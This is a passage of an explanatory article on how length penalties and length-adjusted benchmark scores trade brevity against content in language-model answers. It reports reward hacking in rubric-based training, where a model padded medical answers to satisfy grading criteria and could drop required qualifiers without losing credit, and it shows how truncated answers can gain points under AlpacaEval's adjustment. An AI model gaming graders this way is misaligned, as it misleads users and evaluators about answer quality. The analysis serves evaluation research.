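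The judge's figures for missing information are uncertain. Its agreement with human readers about omissions had a kappa of only 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and it tended to report omissions that the readers didn't see. The answers weren't labeled by version, so a general tendency to over-report would have raised both versions' rates. It could have created the gap between them only if the judge over-reported more often for short answers.

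People read 24 answers from MinimalLM and 24 from the boost alone. None of MinimalLM's was incomplete, but 16 of the others were. This suggests that the guardrails help, but the sample is too small to rule out omissions. If 12% of MinimalLM's answers were incomplete, a sample of 24 would still contain none about 5% of the time. Most of the 16 incomplete answers probably stopped mid-sentence, as 59% of all answers from the boost alone did.

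The guardrails can't catch some omissions, as one of the team's examples shows. Asked about the causes, prevention and management of type 2 diabetes, Mistral-7B wrote 669 tokens normally and 407 with MinimalLM. The shorter answer omits the explanation of insulin resistance and the advice to stop smoking and manage stress. For a smoker, the advice to quit may have been the most useful item. The software marks both answers as complete because both end properly.

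### Why a grader can miss the loss

A grader who sees only the short answer about diabetes has no particular reason to notice that it leaves out smoking. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference it makes when graders also see a fuller answer. Models wrote much less when given rules about wording, such as a ban on commas or the word "the", even without any instruction to be brief. In one case, a ban on commas shortened Llama 3.1 8B's answer from 685 tokens to 297.

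The rules seemed to lower quality by 3.5% on average when an LLM judge scored each answer separately, but by 23% when the same judge compared answers from the same model side by side. Ten human evaluators also compared answers without knowing which was which, and their ratings for information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as their ratings for verbosity and readability. Length bias might explain part of the 23% drop, but the side-by-side comparison evidently detected a real loss.

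The team also listed the factual claims in each ordinary answer and found that about half survived in the restricted answer. Some of the difference is probably normal variation, since a model that answers the same question twice won't make exactly the same claims. Answers could also lose many claims without getting much shorter. Those written under a ban on bullet points and lists kept 89% of their length but only 58% of their claims.

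One of these rules resembles a common brevity instruction, though none of them is a length penalty. Telling the most fragile model not to open with phrases such as "Certainly!" made its answers 40% less comprehensive, so an instruction meant to remove only pleasantries can also remove content.

The models could usually write a fuller answer under the same rules. When they wrote freely first and then rewrote the answer to follow a rule, they kept 59% to 96% of the original length, compared with 13% to 52% when they applied the rule from the start. Writing a full draft and then shortening it might also preserve content under a brevity instruction, but it would use more tokens than the ordinary answer because the model has to write both versions.

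### Qualifiers lost in summaries

Summaries also lose caveats, but that isn't evidence of a length penalty, because anyone who asks for a summary is asking the model to leave things out.

A model might summarise the sentence "In a trial of 60 adults under 40, the drug lowered blood pressure over eight weeks" as "The drug lowers blood pressure." The summary omits who took the drug and for how long, and turns a past result into a general claim. A reader could apply that claim to an 80-year-old who will take the drug for life.

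A model can leave out important caveats and facts even without training under a length penalty, since people do this too, for example in headlines. To find out whether a penalty made such omissions more common, a researcher could compare summaries of the same length from two models that differ only in whether their training included the penalty.

### Text that keeps its facts but is hard to follow

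A model can also save words by compressing the same facts. The 31-word answer about grout could become "Brush-on diluted bleach, ten-minute dwell, rinse, window open; no vinegar or ammonia cleaner combination (toxic gas)." A reader who already knows not to mix bleach with either one can still find every instruction, but a reader who doesn't might think the warning is about mixing vinegar with ammonia, and add one of them to the bleach.

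Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, measured how often models write in ways that are hard for people to process. They collected chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.6. They then counted features that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty:

- pairs of words that rarely occur together
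- long distances between grammatically related words
- three or more nouns in a row
- nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it"
- inanimate subjects with verbs that usually need a living one, as in a conversation "eating its own tail"
- clauses that leave out an optional "that" or "which".

All nine of the stronger models used rare word combinations and inanimate subjects of this kind more often than human writers did. In conversation, most also put grammatically linked words farther apart, stacked more nouns and used more clauses without "that" or "which". But the newest Claude model in the study, Opus 5.5, scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficulty.

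Some of these differences could come from what the models were writing about. To separate wording from meaning, the team translated each sentence into Japanese and back. Most of the difficult features became less common, which suggests that the models could have expressed the same content more plainly. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with people, because machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with more common wording. But the Llama models' text changed much less than the frontier models', so translation doesn't explain the whole effect.

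These measurements describe the text, not its readers. The team didn't test whether people read it more slowly or misunderstood it.

Clark and colleagues propose that training caused the difficult style. Training on mathematics and code rewards correct answers whether or not a person can follow the text, so pressure to save tokens can make the language denser. They couldn't observe the training of the commercial models, so they tested the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each sentence had two correct forms, and one was usually shorter, for example because it left out "that".

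Without a term to keep the model close to its starting point, even the smallest length penalty made it choose the shorter form almost every time. Human writers use both forms, depending on context. The model's preference for short forms spread to other phrases with an optional "that", but to only one of four unrelated constructions. With that term, the preference grew more gradually and didn't spread to any of the unrelated constructions.

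The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without reducing its accuracy. It doesn't show that length penalties caused the style of the commercial models, and leaving out "that" is a much milder change than stacking nouns. Still, a check for omissions would pass the dense version of the grout advice if it only tested whether each fact was present.

### Whether shorter answers contain fewer errors

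Defenders of brevity can reply that a shorter answer makes fewer claims and so contains fewer errors. Suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. An answer with 20 claims would contain one error on average and have a 36% chance of containing none. An answer with eight claims would contain 0.4 errors on average and have a 66% chance of containing none. If the reader needs only those eight claims, the shorter answer is better.

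There is some evidence that wrong answers tend to be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined how two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answered short factual questions. If someone were given a random right answer and a random wrong one, and guessed that the longer one was wrong, they would be correct 67% of the time for one model and 69% for the other.

The study counted refusals as wrong, and a polite refusal is often longer than a name or a date, so refusals may account for some of the pattern. The study also suggests that mistakes make answers longer, because a model adds context to keep a wrong answer coherent and then builds further mistakes on the first one. If so, cutting the answer short could remove the later mistakes but leave the first.

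Shortening can also change the claims that remain, contrary to what the argument assumes. Removing "likely" from a diagnosis, as in the Caveman example, makes a claim stronger without changing the number of claims. The shorter answer about diabetes adds the claim that genetics plays a role in about 30% of cases and lifestyle factors account for the other 70%, but the longer answer contains no such figures. In the tests by Le Jeune and colleagues, asking for brevity made most models more likely to repeat false information.

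Counting errors also ignores omissions. The 13-word answer about grout has no errors by this count, but an empty answer would have none either. Ignoring omissions matters more in clinical answers, where length-adjusted grading can reward a response for leaving out a warning.

### Rewarding brevity only in better answers

In mathematics, a developer can partly protect content by rewarding brevity only in correct answers. Open-ended writing has no clear division between correct and incorrect answers. A reward model might score four answers 0.80, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.60, and a small length penalty can change which of them training encourages.

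Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, propose a method called Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS). It first calculates each answer's advantage from quality alone. It then adds a bonus for brevity, but only to answers whose advantage is already positive, meaning those above the group's average:

$$\tilde A_i=A_i+\lambda h_i$$

The value of h_i depends on how far the answer's length falls below the average for answers with a positive advantage. It is 0 for answers at or above that average and reaches 1 at half of it. The bonus can't turn a negative advantage into a positive one, and long answers of high quality aren't penalized.

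The strength λ depends on how far apart the good answers are in quality. In the version that the team trained,

$$\lambda=s_{\text{all}}\left[\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\left(1-\frac{s_+}{s_{\text{all}}}\right)\right]$$

where s_all is the gap between the group's best reward and its 25th percentile, and s₊ is the gap between the best and worst rewards among answers with a positive advantage. The main settings were β_min = 0.3 and β_max = 0.6. Brevity therefore counts for more when the good answers have similar scores.

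The team compared QGLAS with two alternatives that change the rewards before calculating advantages. Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³) divides each reward by 1 + αL/L̄, where L is the answer's length and L̄ is the group's average. Group Relative Length Control (GRLC), which NVIDIA introduced with its Nemotron 3 Nano model, adjusts rewards separately for the lengths of the reasoning and the final answer. It also gives a bonus to the shortest of each if the response's quality is in roughly the top fifth of its group.

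This constructed example uses α = 0.3 for GR³ and the main settings for QGLAS:

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Advantage from quality alone | Advantage with GR³ | Advantage with QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| B | 600 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| C | 400 | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| D | 400 | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.12 |

GR³ discourages A, the best answer, and encourages C, which is worse than average. QGLAS encourages the answers of above-average quality and discourages those below average, but it encourages B slightly more than A. If A's extra 0.02 points came from a caveat that B lacks, training would still favour the answer without it.

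When the team applied GR³ to stored training outputs, the method reversed 11.7% of advantages with graded rewards, but only 0.3% when the team converted the same rewards to pass or fail. This difference helps explain why a penalty that works for mathematics can cause problems in open-ended writing.

QGLAS mostly reordered pairs that were nearly tied in quality. Under the learned reward model, the bonus reversed 12.3% of pairs in the fifth with the smallest quality gaps and none in the fifth with the largest. A caveat is therefore most likely to be kept when it substantially raises the reward model's score.

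The team trained two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash, and tested them on Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests with a separate set of creative writing tasks. GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The table gives scores for settings that shortened responses by about a third on average across these two sets and IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions.

| | Qwen3-4B, hard prompts | Qwen3-4B, creative writing | GLM-4.7-Flash, hard prompts | GLM-4.7-Flash, creative writing |
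|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.6 | 16.5 | 28.3 | 47.5 |
| No length control | 21.0 | 48.2 | 60.2 | 80.6 |
| GR³ | 17.1 | 45.5 | 50.0 | 78.8 |
| GRLC | 20.1 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77.9 |
| QGLAS | 20.4 | 50.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |

QGLAS scored highest of the three length-control methods in every column. Its leads are larger than the variation between training runs, except for its lead over GRLC on Qwen3-4B's hard prompts, which is smaller. Compared with training without length control, QGLAS scored slightly lower on hard prompts and higher on creative writing. A much stronger setting shortened Qwen3-4B's responses by 46% but reduced the creative writing score to 43.6, so QGLAS doesn't fully remove the trade-off.

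Part of QGLAS's lead over GR³ seems to come from avoiding reversals. When the team set GR³'s reversed advantages to zero, Qwen3-4B kept 87% of the average improvement from reinforcement learning, up from 76%, with almost the same reduction in length. With QGLAS, the model kept 102% of the improvement.

These results don't show whether QGLAS preserves caveats. The lengths include the chain of thought as well as the answer, so much of the reduction may come from text the user never reads. GPT-4.1 judged overall quality, and an answer can score well even if it omits a warning.

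The average also does not show a loss on IFBench, where Qwen3-4B scored 29.2 before reinforcement learning, 26.9 after training without length control, and 26.0 after training with QGLAS. Most of the loss evidently came from the reward model rather than the bonus for brevity. When Weng and colleagues replaced that reward model with a judge that graded answers against a list of criteria, the score rose to 33.1 without length control and 33.4 with QGLAS, even though QGLAS made responses 28% shorter on average.

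## Length-adjusted scores and the omissions they reward

Grading answers against a list of criteria gives a developer more information than a single overall score. Each item on the list, called a rubric criterion, adds or subtracts points when an answer meets it. Training on such lists can make answers much longer. This is one reason benchmark designers use length-adjusted scores, which are quality scores corrected by a formula for the length of the answer. The correction reduces the reward for padding, but it can increase the reward for omitting content.

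### How criteria lengthen answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical questions. Another language model checked which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the share of available points the answer earned. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

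Most of the criteria required an answer to include something, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and few required it to leave something out, such as a false statement. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead.

| Type of criterion | Share of total weight | Met before training | Met after training |
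|---|---|---|---|
| Presence, all kinds | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Presence, safety disclaimers only | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The team also compared answers to the same question from different stages of training. Longer answers met more of the presence criteria, with a correlation of 0.53, but length was unrelated to how many absence criteria an answer met. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the criteria caused the growth in length. They didn't retrain the model with a different balance of criteria to test this.

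Three frontier models ranked the trained model's answers higher on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the criteria, but ranked the original model's answers higher on 78.4% when they graded without them. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model above the original for completeness (5.63 vs. 4.56) but below it for factual correctness (4.00 vs. 4.85) and conciseness (2.80 vs. 5.71). When judging without the criteria, the models were instructed to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several mistakes, which explains some of the preference for the original model.

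A benchmark that counted only these criteria would have shown a large improvement, even though the judges found the new answers less accurate. Adjusting the score for length would shrink the improvement without directly penalizing the mistakes.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, an older benchmark for chat models, shows how much length can affect a score. An LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the score is the model's win rate. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge. When researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

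Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced a correction that has two steps. The team first fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$P(\text{model wins})=\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m-L_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here m is the model, b is the baseline and σ is the logistic function. The difference θ_m − θ_b measures how much better the model is than the baseline in general. The middle term measures the effect of length, where L_m and L_b are the lengths of the two answers and s is the standard deviation of L_m − L_b. The tanh function levels off, so once the difference in length is large, increasing it further has little effect. The last term allows for the difficulty γ_x of each instruction, which may affect the two models differently.

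The team then sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Suppose a model matches the baseline in every other respect, φ is 1, and the model's answers are one standard deviation shorter. The length term is then tanh(−1), or −0.76, and the predicted win rate is 32%. Removing the length term raises the win rate by 18 percentage points, to 50%.

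The regression can't separate length bias from a fair preference for fuller answers, so those 18 points are undeserved if the short answers lost because they left something out.

The adjustment made the benchmark much less sensitive to instructions about length:

| | Asked to be concise | No instruction | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
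| Claude 2.1, raw win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, adjusted | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Dubois and colleagues call their measure of this sensitivity "gameability". It is the standard deviation of a model's win rate across the three prompts, scaled so that models are comparable. Gameability fell from 26% to 10%.

Lower gameability isn't always an improvement. The measure counts any change in score as a fault, but a concise answer may be worse. The models were told to include all the necessary information when being concise, but they may not have done so. GPT-4 Turbo still lost 8.1 points after the length adjustment when it was concise, which could be leftover length bias or a fair deduction for missing content. If the score had no gameability at all, the concise answers would lose no points in either case.

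The adjusted ranking of models also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement fell slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). A ranking also averages over many answers, so it can be right even if the score handles individual omissions badly.

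### Raising the score by cutting answers off

Dubois and colleagues tested whether someone could exploit the adjustment by deleting content. They cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate of the resulting set was 3.7%.

An early version of the adjustment gave a model with some truncated answers a win rate of 25.9%. Its intact answers were as long as the baseline's and won, while its truncated answers were much shorter and lost. The regression therefore attributed the losses to length and predicted a far higher win rate at equal length.

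The final version limits this by discouraging large values of φ, so the regression attributes poor results to the model before attributing them to length. The mutilated set then scored 12.2%, still 8.5 points above its raw win rate.

Truncation wouldn't have been a good way to rank higher on the leaderboard, since three ordinary versions of GPT-4 had adjusted win rates between 30.2% and 38.1% with their full answers. The 8.5 points measure how much credit the adjustment can give for missing text.

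The team compared two simpler corrections. One divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The other calculates separate win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, then averages the two.

| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gameability | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
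| Division by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Average of longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Averaging the two groups fails badly because a few long, winning answers can make up half of the score, no matter how many truncated answers are in the other half. Dividing by a function of length concedes the least, but it is easier to game than the regression. Dubois and colleagues chose the regression partly because its output still behaves like a win rate, so a model compared with itself always scores 50%.

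### When the estimate is unreliable

Developers can still move the adjusted score by changing only the length of the answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained to obey word limits. The model's adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the limit. It scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a commercial model, at the highest-scoring limit and about as well as the original Llama model at the lowest-scoring one.

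The researchers treat this as evidence that developers can game the score. It does show that a single adjusted score depends on the answer length used in testing. But some of the six-point range may reflect real differences in quality, because an answer forced into far fewer words can lose useful content, and the judge is right to score it lower for that.

A more basic problem arises when a model's answers are never close to the baseline's in length. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that the counterfactual relies on the positivity assumption. To estimate how length affects a model's win rate, the regression needs both short and long answers from that model, and AlpacaEval doesn't check that both are present.

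D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Its answers grew by 1,883 characters on average, and its adjusted win rate rose by 7.0 points. Another of their models improved much more on MixEval-Hard, a set of questions with known answers, but gained only 5.1 points on AlpacaEval. They suspect that the long answers made the first model's adjusted score inaccurate, though they didn't test this. Another possible explanation is that the judge, also a version of GPT-4, favored answers that resembled its own.

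The same problem can affect terse models. Suppose a length penalty has trained a model to answer in 50 words when the baseline uses 300. None of its answers show what it would write with another 250 words, so the regression can only extrapolate from the small differences among its short answers. The regression might therefore give the model credit for explanations and warnings it no longer writes.

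Few users would need the estimate even if it were accurate. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. But someone who asks about grout gets the answer the model wrote, with or without the warning, not the one it might have written at a different length.

### The charge for length in HealthBench Professional

Medical benchmarks have taken a simpler approach. HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI built from clinicians' conversations with AI systems, contains 525 cases, each with its own list of weighted criteria. An answer's raw score is the number of points it earns divided by the number of positive points available. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, a paper on a medical system that they tested on the benchmark, report that it then adjusts the score by a fixed amount per character:

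$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{raw score}-c\,(L-2{,}000),\qquad c=0.0000294$$

where L is the number of characters in the answer. They call 2,000 characters the break-even point, which implies that shorter answers receive a bonus. An answer of 1,000 characters then gains 0.0294, or 2.94 percentage points, and one of 3,000 characters loses the same amount. It takes about 340 characters to change the score by one percentage point.

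Suppose someone deletes a passage of ℓ characters that earned w of the W points available. The adjusted score changes by

$$c\,\ell-\frac{w}{W}$$

so the deletion raises the score only if cℓ is larger than w/W. This is the same trade-off that decides what survives a length penalty in training. For a caveat of 300 characters, the result depends almost entirely on whether a criterion covers it:

| Deleted caveat | Change from length | Change from criteria | Net change |
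|---|---|---|---|
| No criterion covers it | +0.88 | 0 | +0.88 |
| Worth 1 of 30 points | +0.88 | −3.33 | −2.45 |
| Worth 5 of 30 points | +0.88 | −16.67 | −15.78 |

The length penalty is therefore far too small to make deleting a well-covered caveat worthwhile. A passage worth one point out of 30 would have to be more than 1,100 characters long before deleting it raised the score.

Requiring a caveat in the grading criteria prevents its omission only if the grader enforces the requirement. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the grader used in training judged a criterion to be met but three stronger models all disagreed. In 16.6% of these cases, the answer made the main claim but lacked a required reason, contrast or qualifier. A model could have left out that content without losing any credit, and a length penalty would have rewarded the omission.

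However, such omissions wouldn't raise the expected score if the grader missed them only occasionally. In the example with five points at stake, deleting the caveat raises the expected score only if the grader overlooks the omission about 95% of the time. With one point at stake, the figure is about 74%. The risk is greatest when a caveat is a minor part of a longer criterion and the grader routinely gives credit for the rest.

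The penalty has a much larger effect on overall length. Answers in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues grew by 3,692 characters, which would have lowered their score by 10.9 points at HealthBench Professional's rate. That is about four-fifths of the 13.5 points they gained on the study's rubric. The comparison is rough because the two rubrics calculate scores slightly differently, but it suggests that the penalty is strong enough to discourage this kind of growth, even though it is small compared with the points for any single criterion.

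Cruz and Rey-Blanco report the coefficient but not how OpenAI estimated it. The method matters because a designer could estimate such a coefficient in at least two ways. One is to plot scores against lengths for many different answers and use the slope. That slope would include points that longer answers received for extra content, so the penalty would partly cancel those points. Another is to pad finished answers and measure how much their scores rise. This would come closer to measuring length bias alone, so the same coefficient would be easier to defend if it were estimated this way.

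The bonus for short answers also applies regardless of quality. A poor answer of 1,000 characters gains as much as an excellent one of the same length, unless its score is already at a limit. By contrast, the training method that Weng and colleagues proposed rewards brevity only in answers of above-average quality.

### A higher score with less credit from the criteria

Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system, MDIA, shows how length adjustment can change a developer's conclusion. For each case, it uses Google's Gemini models in successive steps to gather evidence, choose a specialist prompt, write the answer, and check it.

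Its answers averaged 4,383 characters until the developers set a target of 2,000 to 3,000 in the instructions for the final steps, with a cap of 3,000 on the main text. The instructions were to cut filler but keep drug names, doses, thresholds, time windows, warning signs and possible diagnoses. The average fell to 2,789 characters.

| | Before the length guidance | After the length guidance |
|---|---|---|
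| Average length in characters | 4,383 | 2,789 |
| Adjusted score, graded by GPT-5.4 | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| Charge at the average length | 7.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Implied raw score | 68.7% | 65.0% |
| Score when graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 65.9% |

The third and fourth rows are calculated from the formula and don't appear in the paper. Shortening the answers reduced the length penalty by about 4.7 points, but the adjusted score rose by only 1.1, so the answers must have scored about 3.6 points lower on the criteria.

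That figure is approximate because scores on the benchmark can't fall below zero, and an answer already at zero gains nothing from being shorter. Before the change, 83 of the 525 answers scored zero. If none of them benefited, and the others shrank by about the same amount on average, the implied loss would still be close to three points.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco reach a different conclusion. They attribute the higher score mainly to the smaller length penalty, but they also say that the cap didn't make the answers omit any facts the criteria required. Their evidence is that the number of answers scoring zero fell from 83 to 80. This check can only detect answers that lose all their credit, so it would miss an answer that drops from 80% to 60% because it no longer mentions a drug interaction.

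Gemini's grades support the arithmetic. They fell by 1.9 points, although a footnote in the paper mistakenly calls the change a rise. The paper doesn't make clear whether these grades include the length penalty. The answers lost 1.9 points of credit if the grades don't include it, and more if they do, because the smaller penalty on shorter answers would have offset part of the loss.

None of these changes is large compared with the standard error of each score, which is about two points. Both versions answered the same cases, which should make the difference between them more precise, but Cruz and Rey-Blanco don't report a standard error for that difference. At most, we can say that the adjusted score probably didn't fall, while both graders seem to have found less to reward.

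The totals also don't show what the answers lost. It may have been repetition that happened to satisfy a criterion, or advice that a clinician needed. Cruz and Rey-Blanco warn that counting every character may penalize references, caveats and contraindications (reasons why a particular patient shouldn't have a treatment). They suggest leaving references and appendices out of the character count, and asking clinicians to check how quality changes with length.

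The system also gives some warnings that seem worth their added length. A doctor might ask it to translate a leaflet that recommends loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever. Loperamide can be dangerous when diarrhoea comes with a fever, so the developers added a check that either stops the translation or puts a warning in it. They estimate that checks like this raised the overall score by 2.2 points and the score on cases designed to provoke unsafe answers by 5.0. The overall gain is no larger than the margin of error, but one would expect a gain when the scoring criteria cover the danger.

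Length also complicates comparisons with other systems. MDIA's adjusted score of 62.7% was 3.7 points higher than the published score for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians. Cruz and Rey-Blanco list no average length for ChatGPT for Clinicians' answers. If those answers averaged more than about 4,050 characters, ChatGPT for Clinicians would have the higher raw score, and MDIA's entire lead would come from the length adjustment. If they were about as long as MDIA's, the adjustment would not affect the lead. Readers need the raw score and the average length to tell which is true.

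### Why scores in different length bands can mislead

Cruz and Rey-Blanco chose their target after sorting MDIA's answers by length. Those under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 47%. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 68%, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 71%. The researchers say very short answers score low because they leave out required facts.

Writing more may raise an answer's score, but comparing length bands can't establish this, because the bands contain answers to different questions. Suppose a system knows enough to answer half of its questions well, writes 2,500 characters on each and scores 70%. It knows little about the other half, writes 1,500 characters on each and scores 45%. The longer answers would score 25 points higher, but adding 1,000 characters to the shorter ones wouldn't supply the missing knowledge.

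MDIA probably has some questions of this kind. Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute 62.8% of its zero scores to facts that the underlying model didn't know or failed to recall. Some short answers may also be refusals, and their scores would then depend on whether refusing was right.

Length can also look harmful when it helps, because difficult questions may need long answers that still score badly but would have been worse with less text. A length band's average score reflects both the effect of length and the difficulty of the questions in that band.

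Comparing MDIA before and after the length guidance avoids most of this problem because the questions stayed the same. The comparison is better evidence of what shortening did, but it covers only one change in length and one method of shortening. Testing the same questions at several lengths would show the length at which the loss begins.

### Which scores can detect an answer that is too short

A useful test of any scoring method is whether it distinguishes the 13-word answer about grout from the 31-word one. The shorter answer omits advice and a warning that take up 105 characters.

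| Scoring method | Effect of omitting the advice and warning |
|---|---|
| Win rate adjusted by regression | The answer may lose to a fuller one, but the adjustment can give back part of the loss |
| Win rate under a stated word limit | The answer may lose to a fuller one, and gains nothing for being further below the limit |
| Criteria with HealthBench Professional's charge | The score falls if a criterion covers the warning, and rises by 0.3 points if none covers the omitted text |
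| Criteria with a score of zero for any dangerous error | The score is zero only if the grader counts the omission as an error |
| Number of characters beyond the shortest adequate answer | The omission costs nothing |

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* adds a word limit to each prompt, set to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. That answer is also the baseline. An answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, an LLM judge compares it with the baseline as usual.

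The length limit removes the incentive to pad without creating one to keep cutting. The judge also has a fuller answer to compare with, which makes an omission easier to notice. However, this protection depends on the baseline. If the shortest of the three answers already leaves out the warning, a model that includes it may exceed the limit and lose. Scores also depend on following the length instruction, not just on quality. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49.3% of the prompts and lost those comparisons regardless of what its answers contained.

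Giving dangerous errors a score of zero would stop a model from offsetting them with good style or brevity. But graders usually look for errors in what an answer says, and every statement in the 13-word answer is true. The zero would apply to the omission only if the grading instructions listed "doesn't warn against mixing bleach with ammonia" as an error. For a medical question, someone would have to decide in advance which missing contraindications were serious enough to count.

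Measuring excess length makes sense for questions where a short answer is clearly best, such as what a country's capital is. A designer can write the shortest adequate answer to each question as a reference and count how many more characters a model uses. This detects padding well, but an answer shorter than the reference, even an empty one, has no excess. The designer would need to check first that an answer contains everything in the reference, and count it as incomplete instead of concise if it doesn't.

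## How to measure the trade-off between length and quality

A length-quality curve plots a model's quality against length when the model answers the same tasks at several lengths. A developer needs a curve for each model to tell whether training made the model better at short answers or only made it stop sooner. Testing each model once, at whatever length it happens to write, can't distinguish these two outcomes.

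Suppose a model scores 74% on a benchmark with about 2,000 tokens per answer. After training with a length penalty, it uses about 500 tokens and scores 66%, so the training seems to have lowered the score by eight points. The developer then makes the old model answer the same tasks in about 500 tokens, and it scores 60%.

| | About 500 tokens | About 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 74% |
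| New model | 66% | not measured |

The eight-point fall combines a loss from shortening with a gain from training:

$$66-74=\underbrace{(60-74)}_{\text{shortening}}+\underbrace{(66-60)}_{\text{equal length}}=-14+6$$

Shortening the answers moved the model down its curve, lowering its score by 14 points, while training raised the curve at 500 tokens by six points. A developer who needs 500-token answers should therefore use the new model. If the old model had scored 68% at 500 tokens, asking it to be brief would have worked better than the training.

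The comparison also needs the new model's score with 2,000 tokens, which is missing. If it were 78%, the new model would be better at both lengths. If it were 70%, the curves would cross, and the choice of model would depend on how long the answers can be.

Changing the prompt seems mostly to move a model along its length-accuracy curve. Lee (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tried many instructions to shorten reasoning and found that they all gave about the same trade-off between length and accuracy. Lee's explanation is that each question has a "token complexity", the smallest number of tokens in which the model can solve it.

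When questions need different numbers of tokens, how a model divides its tokens between them matters as much as the average. Suppose eight questions need 200 tokens each and two need 1,700. A model that uses 500 tokens on every question solves eight, while one that uses exactly what each question needs solves all ten with the same average.

### Gains on easy tasks can hide losses on hard ones

An average score can stay the same while a model gets worse at the tasks where people most need help. Suppose 80% of a benchmark's tasks are easy and 20% are hard:

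| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 95% | 50% | 86% |
| New model | 97% | 42% | 86% |

Of 1,000 tasks, the new model solves 16 more easy ones and 16 fewer hard ones. The average weights these equally, although a user could probably have done many of the easy tasks without help.

Something similar appears in the results of Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, a benchmark of 200 questions that measures accuracy and token use together. They report that Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same accuracy as Opus 4.6 with about a quarter of the tokens. The number of correct answers in each subject shows a less even picture:

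| | Coding (60) | Science (40) | Mathematics (100) | All (200) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 53 | 28 | 88 | 169 | 28,582 |
| Opus 4.7 | 51 | 34 | 81 | 166 | 7,481 |

The newer model answered six more science questions correctly than the older one, but seven fewer mathematics questions. A difference of seven in 100 could be chance, and the models differ in more than length, so this isn't evidence that shorter reasoning hurt mathematics. But the overall score couldn't have shown such a loss. Du and colleagues also chose the questions on which models varied most in token use, so the token saving may be smaller on ordinary questions.

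### A protocol for comparing two models

A comparison that can detect these problems has seven steps:

1. Run both models on the same tasks at several lengths, including the length that each model chooses for itself.
2. Count reasoning tokens and answer tokens separately.
3. Sort the tasks by difficulty in advance, using the old model's solve rates.
4. List the content that each answer needs before anyone sees the outputs.
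5. Compare the models task by task, and calculate an interval for each difference.
6. Check the grader with good answers cut short and short answers padded with filler.
7. Add the cost of any follow-up questions that the shorter answers cause.

### Choosing lengths and counting tokens

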